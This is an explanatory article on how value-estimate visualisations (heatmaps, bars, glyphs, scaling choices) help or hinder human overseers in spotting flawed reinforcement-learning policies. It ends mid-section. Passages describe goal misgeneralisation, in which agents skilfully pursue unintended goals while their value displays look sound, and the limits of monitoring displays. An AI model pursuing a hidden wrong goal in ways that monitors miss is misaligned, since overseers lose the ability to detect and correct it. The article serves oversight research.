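# Which visual encodings help people detect flawed learned policies

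## Learned policies, value estimates and visual channels

A learned policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action and that a system acquires through training rather than from a programmer. Such policies steer simulated cars, play video games, operate phones and, in research settings, recommend drug treatments. Most come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Many of these systems also learn to predict how much reward lies ahead. Engineers draw these predictions, called value estimates, as coloured maps, bars, arrows or small symbols to check whether a policy acts sensibly. The same numbers can take any of these forms, and the question is whether some forms help people find flawed policies and whether others systematically hide certain flaws.

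### From rewards to value estimates

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the basic loop. An agent, meaning the system that acts, is in some state $s$. Its policy $\pi$ picks an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number to what just happened. A single reward is a poor guide, because a good move often pays off much later. What counts is the return, the total reward from some moment onwards, which *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a paper on training robot controllers, defines as

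$$G_t = r_t + \gamma \, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 \, r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its weight.

The other quantities build on the return. The state value $V$ is the average return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy from there. The action value $Q$ is the average return if the agent first takes action $a$, whatever the policy would have picked, and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage $A$ is the difference between the two, that is, how much better an action is than the policy's usual conduct in that state:

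$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s]$$

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s, a]$$

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over runs under the policy, and whatever follows the bar is where those runs start.

A system with Q-values can turn them into a policy by taking the action with the highest $Q$ in every state, which is called the greedy policy. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) defines the action gap as the difference in value between the best action and the second best. A larger gap makes the greedy choice more clear-cut.

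These definitions describe true averages, which nobody knows outside very small problems. A trained network only estimates them, and its estimates can be wrong.

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a crossing in a warehouse. A delivery gives a reward of 100 and a fall gives −100. Either one ends the run, and there are no other rewards and no discounting. The robot's network estimates $Q$ as 52 for left, 50 for right, 30 for up and −10 for down, so the greedy policy goes left. The estimated $V$ of the crossing is 52, the advantages are 0, −2, −22 and −62, and the action gap is 2. But the left corridor runs past an open stairwell. Of every ten robots that turn left, seven fall and three deliver, so the true expected return of left is −40.

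The estimate for left is off by 92 points. If the estimate for right is about correct, the action that leads by two points on the screen is about ninety points worse in the warehouse. Nobody could work this out from the four numbers, however well they were displayed.

### Policy flaws and their traces

A policy flaw is any property that makes a policy act badly in some situations, whether or not the value estimates show it. Some flaws show up in the numbers much more clearly than others. The table lists seven flaws, each with something harmless that can look the same on screen.

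| Policy flaw | Trace in the value estimates | Harmless look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action in one region | The wrong action has the highest Q there; the numbers may look ordinary otherwise | A correct action that surprises the viewer |
| Indecision | Action gap near zero; the top action may flip between neighbouring states | Two actions that really are equally good |
| Overestimation | Estimates above the returns that actual runs produce | Equal inflation everywhere, which leaves every choice the same |
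| Estimates outside the possible range | Values beyond the largest or smallest return that the rewards allow | An early excursion from which training recovers |
| Q-values that ignore the action | Advantages near zero in almost every state, while V varies sensibly | A stretch of states where the action makes no difference |
| Coherent pursuit of a wrong goal | High, orderly estimates that climb towards the wrong target | A sound policy on its way to the right target |
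| Decline after further training | None in a single snapshot; changed estimates between two snapshots | Ordinary fluctuation during training |

A wrong action in one region can be hard to see even when every Q-value is on the screen. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes a scenario in which a simulated box-collecting robot can hold two boxes but has learned to carry one at a time. In one state it could pick up a second box but moves east instead, and the Q-value for picking up is only slightly below that for moving east. The imaginary user notices the fault because he knows the robot can hold two boxes. Without that knowledge, he would see a policy that is consistent with its Q-values.

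Indecision seems easier, since the gap can be computed and drawn, but what a small gap means is less clear. Bellemare and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating gives a reward of 1 and a 50% chance of moving to a very bad state. Abstaining is worth 0 and eating is worth $-\varepsilon$, so the gap is $\varepsilon$, and an estimation error of that size is enough to flip the choice. If the agent then eats cake every time, its value is $-\varepsilon/(1-\gamma/2)$, which is nearly twice the loss the gap suggests when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The loss is larger because $Q$ assumes the agent eats once and then acts optimally, while the flawed policy eats on every visit.

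*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) offers a more reassuring view, in which a small gap between two actions' values makes choosing the wrong one more likely but less harmful, and a large gap does the reverse. This holds for true values, but a display shows estimates. At the warehouse crossing, the estimated gap is 2, while the wrong choice may lose 90. A near-tie on the screen is therefore a reason to look closer, since much may still be at stake.

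Q-learning, a common training method, tends to overestimate because it moves each estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted highest estimate in the next state. The highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be one that is too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) gives a lower bound on this effect for a state in which all $m$ actions are equally good. If the errors of the estimates cancel out and their average square is $C$, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For example, with four actions and errors of 10, 10, 10 and −30 points, the estimates are right on average, but the highest is 10 too high. Left may have had the highest estimate at the warehouse crossing because its estimate was too high by the most.

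Inflated estimates don't always do harm. If every value rises by the same amount, the ranking of the actions doesn't change, so neither does the policy. In practice the errors differ between states and actions. The same paper tested DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen image, and compared its estimates during training with the discounted returns that the finished policy collected. In six games the estimates ended up well above the returns. In the most extreme cases, the game scores dropped when the overestimation began. This is also an example of a policy getting worse with further training, and a person looking at one late snapshot would have had no earlier score to compare it with.

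Some value estimates are so high that they can be shown to be wrong without any data. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) used this bound to test variants of DQN, which they trained on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings and three runs each. Among the runs with plain Q-learning, 61% produced estimates beyond 100 at some point. Estimates often exceeded a million and then usually fell back below the bound, so a check at the end of training would have missed many of these errors.

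A toy case shows how this can happen. Two states have estimated values $w$ and $2w$, where $w$ is a single adjustable weight. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. If training updates only the first state, which leads to the second, each update changes $w$ in proportion to $(2\gamma - 1)w$. When $\gamma$ is above one half, every update pushes $w$ further from zero. This example combines the three parts of the "deadly triad" in the title: the system learns estimates from other estimates, shares parameters between states, and trains on data whose mix of states differs from what its policy would encounter. In the experiment, value estimates did not grow without limit in any run, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook treatment, still lists unbounded estimates as a possible result of the combination.

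*Digi-Q* (2025) describes agents that operate Android phones by tapping and typing, and compares several ways of learning their Q-values. One variant, which used features from two ready-made models, converged to Q-values that roughly matched a state-only value and hardly changed with the action. A map of $V$ for such an agent could look healthy, because the network may well have learned to identify promising screens, even though its Q-values barely distinguish good taps from bad ones. This variant still scored 47.6% on unseen shopping tasks, compared with 25.0% for the policy that generated the training data and 58.0% for the full method. An agent can therefore perform respectably with nearly useless action values, at least when its training data comes from reasonable behaviour.

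A policy that pursues the wrong goal is probably the hardest case for a value display. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes it from plain incompetence. An incompetent policy blunders in situations unlike its training, whereas a policy with a misgeneralised goal skilfully pursues something its designers did not intend. In one example, an agent was trained to open boxes with keys in a world where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them long after most had stopped being useful. Its value estimates would presumably rise as it approached the next key, much as a sound policy's would as it approached a box.

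An agent's value estimates can also fail to match its behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that had learned to run right towards a coin, which usually lay beside the end wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the critic, the part of the network that estimates $V$, gave its highest value just left of the wall, but the agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. A display that shows both the values and the path reveals this mismatch. A viewer who saw only the values would think the agent was trying to reach the wall, and one who saw only the path would guess that it was just trying to go right.

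Goal misgeneralisation is still an open problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found it again in small grid worlds under standard training, which maximises average return over random levels. Training to minimise the largest shortfall from the best possible return was more robust, but it did not always produce the policy that theory recommends.

### Turning values into marks

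To draw a number, a designer has to attach it to a visible property of a mark, called a visual channel. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (Quadri and Rosen, 2021) lists position, length, angle, area, volume, shading, direction, curvature and colour. It is useful to distinguish channels from encodings, although the literature often uses the terms interchangeably. An encoding is the full rule that turns numbers into marks, including the choice of quantity, scale and channel. Two displays can both use colour but have different encodings because one colours $V$ and the other colours the action gap.

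The survey also sorts experiments by the viewer's task. Its eleven tasks include reading a value, finding the largest value, comparing values and finding anomalies. An overseer does all of these at different times. They find the largest of four values when checking which action has the highest value at the warehouse crossing, and look for anomalies when scanning the whole warehouse for odd crossings. Researchers have ranked the channels by accuracy, but a ranking for one task may not hold for another.

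Most displays of learned policies use one of a few forms. A heatmap colours each state by its value. A bar chart represents each action by the length of a bar. Arrows suit actions that are movements. Some figures in *Policy Representation via Diffusion Probability Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) have an arrow at each of 49 points, whose direction and length show the action. Others in the paper show the values of 10,000 states as the height of a surface. A glyph combines several numbers in one small mark, such as a star with a spike for each action. A time series plots an estimate over the steps of a run or over training.

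Many tools combine these forms. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several, including PolicyExplainer, by Mishra and colleagues. Its overview panels show the policy and the state values, and a detail panel gives each action a swatch coloured by its Q-value, with a border around the chosen action. Another chart ranks states by how critical they are, which the designers define as the highest Q-value minus the average over all actions. At the warehouse crossing, this is 52 − 30.5 = 21.5, the average loss in value from choosing an action at random. The state therefore counts as fairly critical, even though its action gap is only 2, and ranking states by action gap would give a different list.

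Here is the crossing as a bar chart, with one block for every two points and the vertical line at zero:

```
left         |██████████████████████████
right        |█████████████████████████
up           |███████████████
down    █████|
```

A viewer who looks for the near-tie can see it in the bars, where the top bar has a single extra block. In a heatmap of $V$, the same crossing is one square with a value of 52, which would be medium red on a scale from blue at −100 through white at zero to red at 100. The viewer can see that the crossing is in a promising part of the warehouse and compare it at once with hundreds of others, which the bars don't allow. The heatmap doesn't show the near-tie, because $V$ here keeps only the top value.

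Neither drawing shows the −40. To show it, someone has to run the policy from the crossing, record the result and add it as a second mark. The 2016 study of overestimation did this in a time series, plotting the actual return as a horizontal line next to the curve of estimates. In *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior*, a 2025 study of simulated driving, Gros, Groß and colleagues leave out value estimates. They run the policy many times and place a glyph of four rings at each map position. The innermost ring represents crashes, the outer rings represent situations one, two or three steps from a crash, and colour shows how often each occurred. Such a glyph would reveal the stairwell whatever the network predicted, as long as enough of the recorded runs turned left.

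### Who the overseers are

The users of these displays have different jobs. Gros and colleagues have in mind domain experts who inspect a policy before anyone uses it and either certify it or identify its shortcomings. These experts have time to compare states, replay runs and ask for more data, whereas an operator works while the system is running, often under pressure. Mishra and colleagues built their tool for a third group, people who know little about reinforcement learning but need to understand an agent's decisions. These people need an explanation of Q-values before they can understand a chart of them.

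A seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025 examined what oversight requires of such people. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, defines human oversight as people monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically at run time, to reduce risks sufficiently. According to the report, effective oversight depends on epistemic access (the overseer can find out what matters about the situation), causal power (the overseer can change what happens), self-control and fitting intentions. A display mainly helps with epistemic access, so even a perfect picture of the warehouse crossing is of little use to an operator who cannot stop the robot.

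The definition and the law both focus on oversight at run time. As the report explains, Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act require oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use, by people who can stop the system or override its output. Deployers must assign this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act specifies little about technical design, so developers decide what the overseer's screen should look like. An engineer who certifies a policy in advance is not overseeing it in this narrow sense, but the engineer's task of recognising a flaw from a picture is similar enough that "oversight display" can cover any screen from which a person is meant to judge whether a learned system acts acceptably.

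An encoding that works for an engineer who has an afternoon to study it may fail an operator who has a few seconds, as in the seminar's example of autonomous driving. One remote overseer looks after a fleet of vehicles without watching any of them continuously. When a vehicle meets a critical situation, it alerts the overseer, who has to drop another task, understand the scene and choose a response, while the vehicle handles whatever cannot wait. Another working group concluded that run-time overseers should have different interfaces from others, such as auditors.

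Langer and colleagues include error detection among the things an evaluation should measure. A hit is a flaw that the overseer correctly reports, and a false alarm is a report of a flaw where there is none. Suppose an engineer inspects 200 warehouse crossings, ten of which have a flaw, and flags 30. If eight of the flagged crossings are flawed, she has eight of ten possible hits and 22 of 190 possible false alarms. Some of the false alarms may be crossings with a small action gap where both directions are fine. A colleague who flagged all 200 would get all ten hits but also 190 false alarms, so a hit rate means little without the number of false alarms. Finer measures of detection start from these two counts.

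## What scaling and summarising remove from a display of values

An overseer can miss a flaw because it is hard to see or because it isn't in the picture. Only experiments with people can establish which flaws are hard to see, but arithmetic is enough to show which are missing, because nobody can tell two sets of values apart if they produce the same picture.

Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, built a theory of chart design on this idea. Their method is to change the data and ask what happens to the picture. A confuser is a change that matters but leaves the picture as it was. If $q$ stands for the values, $v$ for the encoding and $\alpha$ for the change, the definition in *Algebraic Visualization Design for Pedagogy* comes down to

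$$v(\alpha(q)) = v(q) \quad \text{although} \quad \alpha(q) \neq q$$

A hallucinator is the reverse of a confuser: the picture changes a lot when the data have changed only trivially. Every chart has confusers, and *What are Table Cartograms Good for Anyway?* (2021) concludes that designers should choose them to suit the task. For a value display, that means deciding which changes in the estimates an overseer can safely miss.

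Designers can easily remove information from a chart without noticing. *Designing for Disclosure in Data Visualizations* (Mehta, Kindlmann and Kale, 2025) examined 425 charts from 132 research papers and found that every one used at least one operation that hides or distorts part of the data. In 314 of them, the data was summarised, for example by averaging, sorting values into bins or merging several variables into one. The paper treats scale separately, as a matter of emphasis that affects how easily a viewer sees a difference, not whether the chart contains it. But a screen can show only a limited number of colours, so a wide enough scale also removes differences by giving different values the same colour.

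### One set of Q-values on two scales

Racetrack is a standard test problem for planning under uncertainty, in which a car on a grid has to reach a goal without hitting a wall. At each step the car can keep its velocity or accelerate by one unit in one of eight directions, which makes nine actions. The road is slippery, so an acceleration sometimes has no effect. *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack* (Groß, Klauck and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that draws the car's Q-values for engineers who have to decide whether its policy is safe.

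The rewards in their version lie between −100 and 100, and so do all true Q-values. The networks did not respect these limits. Their highest estimates were only slightly above 100, but the lowest fell below −1500, a return that nothing on the track could produce. After talking to domain experts, the designers clamped the values by default and kept the full range as an option. The tool converts each Q-value $q_i$ into a scaled value $\omega_i$ in one of two ways:

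$$\omega_i = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{q_i}{100}, -1, 1\right) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \omega_i = \frac{q_i}{q_{\max}}$$

Here $q_{\max}$ is the largest absolute Q-value in whatever policy or group of policies the user is inspecting.

Suppose the colour scale has 256 steps, a common size, and $q_{\max}$ is 1500. The table compares the two options with a logarithmic scale, which the tool doesn't offer. This scale places each value according to the logarithm of one plus its absolute value, keeping the original sign.

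| Scale | Points per colour step | Q of 52 against 47 | Q of −100 against −1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamped at ±100 | 0.78 | 6.4 steps | No difference |
| Full range, ±1500 | 11.7 | 0.43 steps | 119 steps |
| Logarithmic, ±1500 | Varies | 1.7 steps | 47 steps |

On the clamped scale, an engineer has a fair chance of seeing a gap of 5 points but cannot see that the network predicts returns the track cannot produce. The full range shows these impossible predictions, but two values 5 points apart will get the same colour more often than not. This is because all the returns that the track can produce share 17 of the 256 colour steps, while nearly half the scale, from 100 up to 1500, stays almost empty. The logarithmic scale preserves a little of both kinds of information. These figures are a best case, since people need more than one step to notice a difference.

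Showing a value in two ways doesn't help if both use the same scaled number. The tool's most detailed glyph shows each value as a colour and as the length of a spike. If the longest spike is 30 pixels long, a difference of 5 between two values shows up as a difference in length of 1.5 pixels on the clamped scale and 0.1 pixels on the full range.

Scaling to the full range of values has another drawback when an engineer compares policies. Suppose she is viewing a sound policy with values between −100 and 100, then loads a broken one with values down to −1500. The sound policy's spikes shrink to a fifteenth of their length and its colours fade, which hides small differences between its values. This is called a hallucinator, because the display of the sound policy changes although its data does not.

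Clamping is a defensible default for someone who mainly wants to know which way the car will go, but a bad one for someone deciding whether to trust the network, because it hides the impossible estimates. A simple fix would be to keep the clamped scale and give values beyond the limits their own colour. Mehta and colleagues note that charts with cut-off points often use separate markings for values outside them. This would use two of the 256 steps. The engineer still couldn't tell −101 from −1500, but she would know which values to investigate.

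### Three glyphs for one state

The tool's simplest glyph, which 55% of participants in its user study preferred, shows only the chosen action. It is a coloured drop whose tip points in the direction of the acceleration, or a black disc if the car keeps its velocity. The designers considered arrows, but a thin arrow leaves little room for colour, and an arrow can't represent an unchanged velocity.

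At the warehouse crossing, where the estimates are 52 for left, 50 for right, 30 for up and −10 for down, the drop would point left. It would look the same if the estimates were 100 for left and −100 for everything else. Any change that keeps the same action on top is a confuser for this glyph, so the drop doesn't show the action gap. A viewer might suspect a near-tie where neighbouring drops point in different directions, but the top two estimates can be nearly tied throughout a region while the same action stays on top everywhere in it. However, the drop doesn't use a colour scale for the values, so an estimate of −1500 elsewhere on the map can't distort it.

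Groß and colleagues added an aggregated glyph to show at a glance how clear-cut the decision is. It combines all nine actions into one direction:

$$d = \frac{1}{9} \sum_{i=1}^{9} \omega_i \, a_i$$

Each $a_i$ is an acceleration, written as a pair of numbers chosen from −1, 0 and 1. The drop now points along $d$ and gets longer as $d$ does. An acceleration with a negative value contributes in the opposite direction, so a strongly negative estimate for accelerating left pushes the drop to the right.

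Because the nine accelerations add up to zero, $d$ is zero whenever all nine Q-values are equal, and the glyph becomes a black disc. A car that will hit the wall whatever it does, with nine Q-values of −100, therefore gets the same glyph as a car on an open straight with nine Q-values of 90. This is a serious flaw in a display meant to help engineers find dangerous states.

Many more pairs of value sets produce the same glyph. The formula turns nine numbers into two, which leaves seven independent ways to change the values without changing the glyph. One is to raise all nine by the same amount, at least until clamping takes effect. Another is to change the value of coasting (keeping the current velocity), which drops out of the sum because its acceleration is (0, 0). If the other eight actions have equal values, the glyph is a black disc whether coasting is the only safe action or the only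 fatal one.

The warehouse robot has four actions instead of nine, so the sum has four terms. With left as (−1, 0) and up as (0, 1), it gives

$$d = \frac{1}{4}\,(-0.52 + 0.50,\;\; 0.30 + 0.10) = (-0.005,\;\; 0.10)$$

The drop points almost straight up, towards the action with the third-highest estimate, while the robot turns left. This happens because the values for left and right nearly cancel, and the negative value for down counts as support for up. A viewer who took the drop for the robot's next move would predict the wrong one. If the drop later changed direction, the viewer couldn't tell from it which estimate had changed. Mehta and colleagues use the term "jumblers" for changes like this, which people can see but can't interpret.

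The most detailed design, the Q-Glyph proper, shows all nine values and loses only what clamping and rounding remove. A central ring represents keeping the velocity unchanged, and the eight spikes around it represent the accelerations, pointing outwards for positive values and inwards for negative. Colour also shows each value, and a grid pattern marks the highest.

A display that shows every Q-value gives people a lot to look at. One of the three tracks in the study has 233 free cells, which at 25 velocities per cell makes 5,825 states and 52,425 Q-values. A computer evaluated 733,000 combinations of state and policy on a larger track in 3.2 seconds, but for a person the glyphs soon become too small or too many. When the designers stacked the Q-Glyphs of several policies on top of each other, similar values produced similar colours and neighbouring glyphs merged, so they had to darken the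 spaces between the glyphs.

Simple and detailed displays can each reveal flaws that the other obscures. In one of the tool's case studies, the simple drops correctly led out of a dead end, but only the full glyphs showed that the network hardly distinguished between the other accelerations. This influenced the designers' choice of discount factor. In another case, a policy that had completed 70% of its training steered towards the goal from several positions where the fully trained policy stood still. The Q-values behind this decline had hardly changed, so the full glyphs looked much alike, but the drops changed from coloured pointers to black discs. When a tiny change in value flips the action, it is much easier to see in a display of chosen actions than in a display of values.

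### Averages and moving scales

Glyphs at least keep the states separate, but many displays combine them into a single curve because it is a convenient way to follow a long training run. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the paper that introduced DQN, tracked the highest Q-value in each of a fixed set of game states and plotted the average. This average rose smoothly while actual scores fluctuated, so it was a more stable sign of progress.

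The average estimate is a poor way to find a flaw. Suppose the warehouse has 200 crossings and the estimate for one of them is 92 points too high. The average rises by 0.46 points, just as it would if every estimate were 0.46 points too high, which would be harmless. The average also depends on which states are included. The Atari states came from an agent that acted at random before training began, so they probably included few or none that only a skilled player reaches.

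Averages can also mislead. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) defines a mirage as a chart that seems to support a message at first glance but doesn't on closer inspection of the chart, the data or the analysis. In its main example, many countries have no energy-use figure for 2012, but neither a line chart of the world total nor one of the mean shows that data are missing. The total appears to fall sharply that year, while the mean appears to rise sharply because the remaining countries are rich ones that use a lot of energy.

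Value displays can create the same false impression when robots drop out of the data. Suppose ten robots turn left at the crossing, each with an estimate of 52. Seven fall down the stairwell, and the other three have estimates of 90 once they are past it. A chart that averages only the robots still running would climb from 52 to 90 because it leaves out the seven that fell. If the chart counted each fallen robot as −100, the average would drop to −43.

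McNutt and colleagues borrow a technique from software testing to find mirages automatically. A program changes the data in a way that should have a predictable effect, redraws the chart and compares the two versions. For a bar chart of averages, it might resample the records behind each bar a hundred times and check whether the taller bar stays taller, which would reveal a difference that depends on one outlier. The method would also reveal that the Racetrack tool's clamped display doesn't change when every −100 is replaced with −1500.

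Rescaling the colours for every frame also loses information. Some displays give the lowest value in each frame the bottom colour and the highest value the top colour, so that every frame uses the whole scale. The picture then stays the same if all the values double or if they all rise by a thousand. An overseer watching such a display during training would not see that the estimates were becoming inflated overall.

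Per-frame scaling also makes trivial differences look large. A state with Q-values of 50.03, 50.02, 50.01 and 50.00 gets the same colours as one with 90, 30, −30 and −90 when each is rescaled separately. The phone agents in *Digi-Q* whose Q-values hardly changed with the action would look as decisive on this display as agents whose Q-values clearly favoured one action. A single bad estimate can also change the colours of all the other values. If the values in a heatmap run from 0 to 60, a crossing with a value of 52 sits 87% of the way up the scale. If one estimate elsewhere jumps to 600, the same crossing drops to 9%.

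McNutt and colleagues show a static version of the problem in a chart where the world's life expectancy and energy use seem to rise together. Life expectancy rose by 4% and energy use by 30%, but each has its own axis, and one of the axes starts at 55. A fixed scale with a printed legend avoids this problem, but the designer must again choose between clamping and stretching.

### Scoring a display by reconstruction

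*The Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth* (Bujack, Lo and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information an encoding loses by how accurately a program can reconstruct the original data from the picture. For a coloured map, the program divides the colour scale into intervals of about one just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that people detect reliably. It then matches each pixel to the closest interval and assigns it the value at that interval's centre.

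One study tested all the colour scales in Matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, on a map of terrain heights. Scales that use similar colours for different values did worst. Among scales that keep their colours in order, the error shrank as the number of distinguishable colours grew, and plain grey did badly because its shades are hard to tell apart. The ranking changed when the terrain was drawn as a shaded three-dimensional surface, where light and shadow interfere with the colours.

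The same kind of score can compare the two Racetrack scales. Suppose that nearly all Q-values are spread evenly between −100 and 100 and that a program reads them back from 256 colours. The average squared error is about 0.05 on the clamped scale and 11.4 on the full range. But on the clamped scale the program reads −1500 as roughly −100, a squared error of nearly two million. If even one value in 172,000 is that low, the full range has the lower average error, so a single such value would be enough on the track with 52,425 Q-values. With absolute instead of squared errors, the full range does better only when about one value in 500 is that low.

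The verdict therefore depends heavily on how the score adds up errors. With squared errors, a single wild estimate determines which scale scores best, and a gap of 5 disappears on that scale. That scale suits an engineer who is looking for impossible estimates, but not one who is looking for near-ties. Bujack and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limitation, writing that accurate reconstruction is neither sufficient nor necessary for a good visualisation, since many good ones simplify or exaggerate on purpose. In their test on a simulated asteroid impact, the large, uniform background strongly influenced which picture scored best. For an oversight display, it would make more sense to score how well the program recovers the quantity the overseer needs, such as the action gap or the set of impossible values.

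### Faithful pictures of wrong estimates

Even if a display passes every such test and a viewer can recover each Q-value exactly, the Q-values can still be wrong, as they are at the warehouse crossing.

Two warehouses could be identical except that one has a railing around the stairwell. If the robot's network doesn't detect the railing, it estimates the value of moving left as 52 in both. The true value is about 52 with the railing and −40 without it. Any picture made from the estimates alone is the same for both warehouses, so the railing is a confuser for every possible encoding of the estimates.

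Some wrong estimates are easy to spot, such as the −1500 in Racetrack. Others can be spotted because they are inconsistent with neighbouring estimates. The Bellman equation states that the true value of an action equals the next reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does after that. When estimates are used instead of true values, the difference between the two sides is the Bellman error. A viewer who checks that a heatmap climbs steadily towards the goal, without odd jumps, is roughly checking for this error by eye.

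Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show how little the test proves. Let $\Delta$ be the value error, the difference between an estimate and the true value. The Bellman error $\epsilon$ is then

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma \, \mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')]$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. If both estimates are too high, the errors largely cancel. At $\gamma = 0.99$, estimates that are all 100 points too high have a Bellman error of 1. Estimates that are randomly 1 point too high or too low have an average absolute Bellman error of 1 as well. Judged by how well they fit together, the two sets are equally good, though one is a hundred times further from the truth.

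When the data have gaps, the mismatch can be zero even if the estimates are wrong. In a world without rewards, every state's true value is zero. If the data contain only a step from one state to another, estimates of $C$ for the first state and $C/\gamma$ for the second fit that step perfectly for any number $C$.

This happens with real training methods too. Fujimoto and colleagues estimated the values of expert policies for simulated walking robots, using data from noisier versions of the same policies. One method directly minimised the Bellman error. The other repeatedly fitted its estimates to targets calculated from an earlier version of themselves. On the humanoid robot with the noisiest data, direct minimisation produced much more consistent estimates, with a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07 compared with 484 for the other method. But its estimates were off by 63% of the average true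 value, compared with 10% for the other method.

If the Bellman error is zero for every state and action, the value estimates must be correct. But checking this requires the actual rewards and transitions for everything the policy might encounter, and a picture of the estimates doesn't contain them.

The warehouse robot's error is coherent in this way. Its estimate of 52 for left would be correct if 76 of every 100 robots delivered and 24 fell. If the estimates along the corridor are based on the same odds, each one agrees with the next and the heatmap shows an unbroken stretch of medium red. Clamping removes nothing here, since every value is within the limits. The full Q-Glyph would accurately show all four estimates at the crossing, and left would still look like the best direction.

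The display therefore needs the observed return as a second mark. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, ran trained Atari agents and averaged the difference between each prediction and the return that followed. Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues had designed to reduce overestimation, still overestimated in 56 of 57 games. The newer method in the paper overestimated less in 42 games and played better in 47, but some variants with even less overestimation played worse. Average overestimation is therefore normal for such networks and not much of a warning. An overseer needs to see the difference at each state, drawn beside the estimate.

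At the crossing, ten recorded runs with seven falls and three deliveries would be enough to show that the estimate of 52 is wrong, because if it were right, three or fewer deliveries in ten would happen only about 0.3% of the time. A single replay is much less reliable, because the robot arrives three times out of ten and everything seems fine. The greedy robot never turns right, so the runs contain no return for the right-hand corridor. Somebody has to send it that way deliberately to find out whether the estimate of 50 is any more accurate.

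Observed return can also miss flaws, because it depends on the reward function. If the designers had forgotten to penalise falls, the average return for left would be 30, and a network that predicted 30 would look perfectly calibrated while robots kept falling down the stairwell. Showing outcomes directly helps. *TraceVis*, the tool that Groß and colleagues extended with their glyphs, colours each cell of the racetrack by the probability of a crash from there and marks where on the walls the crashes happen. This requires complete runs from every starting position and velocity, which is feasible on a small grid but soon becomes impractical in traffic. A later driving display by Gros and colleagues shows crashes and near-crashes, and they list adding Q-values as future work. In the warehouse example, combining the two would show a 70% chance of a fall next to the estimate of 52.

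## Experiments on reading and comparing a few values

At the warehouse crossing, an overseer has to compare a value of 52 for left with 50 for right. Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how well people make such comparisons. The experiments in this section used plain charts rather than displays of a learned policy's value estimates, but reading any value display involves the same steps.

### The classic ranking

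Much of the usual advice on choosing a channel comes from experiments that the statisticians Cleveland and McGill published in 1984. They showed people two values in a chart and asked what percentage the smaller was of the larger. *Computational Models of Visualization Perception* (Long, 2026) describes the part with bar charts, in which people judged the ratio more accurately when both bars stood on the same baseline than when the bars started at different heights. Cleveland and McGill proposed that people compare the positions of the tops if there is a shared baseline, and otherwise have to compare lengths, which is harder. Neighbouring bars were also easier to compare than bars far apart.

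In 2010, Heer and Bostock repeated the work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and confirmed the ranking, with position first, length second, and angle and area behind them. The ranking later went into textbooks and into software that picks charts automatically.

Lightness, which many heatmaps use to encode values, also ranks low, but only on the basis of expert judgment. McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels* that they knew of no measurement of lightness in the two-value task.

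According to the ranking, the warehouse crossing should be shown with bars on a common baseline. The Q-Glyph from the Racetrack tool ranks lower because its spikes point in eight directions and share no baseline, so a viewer has to compare their lengths.

### From two values to several

The ranking holds up well for comparing two values but not for comparing groups of values. In *Perceptual proxies for extracting averages in data visualizations*, Yuan, Haroz and Franconeri asked 37 people online which of two racing teams had taken longer. The program made the difference smaller after each right answer and larger after each wrong one. With one car per team, people could detect a difference of about 1.7 pixels with either dots or bars on a shared baseline, but needed 6.6 pixels when the bars started at different heights.

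With two cars per team, people had to compare averages. The thresholds were 7.1 pixels for ordinary bars, 7.6 for bars at different heights and 9.4 for dots, so the shared baseline no longer gave a measurable advantage. With six cars per team, the three charts were again about equal and the average threshold was 11 pixels.

These thresholds probably overstate people's ability, because the procedure settles at the point where half the answers are right, which people could achieve by guessing. In a second experiment, which used a stricter procedure with 40 people, the threshold for equal groups of six or ten was 26 pixels. The thresholds are therefore better for comparing charts than for deciding how many pixels a display needs.

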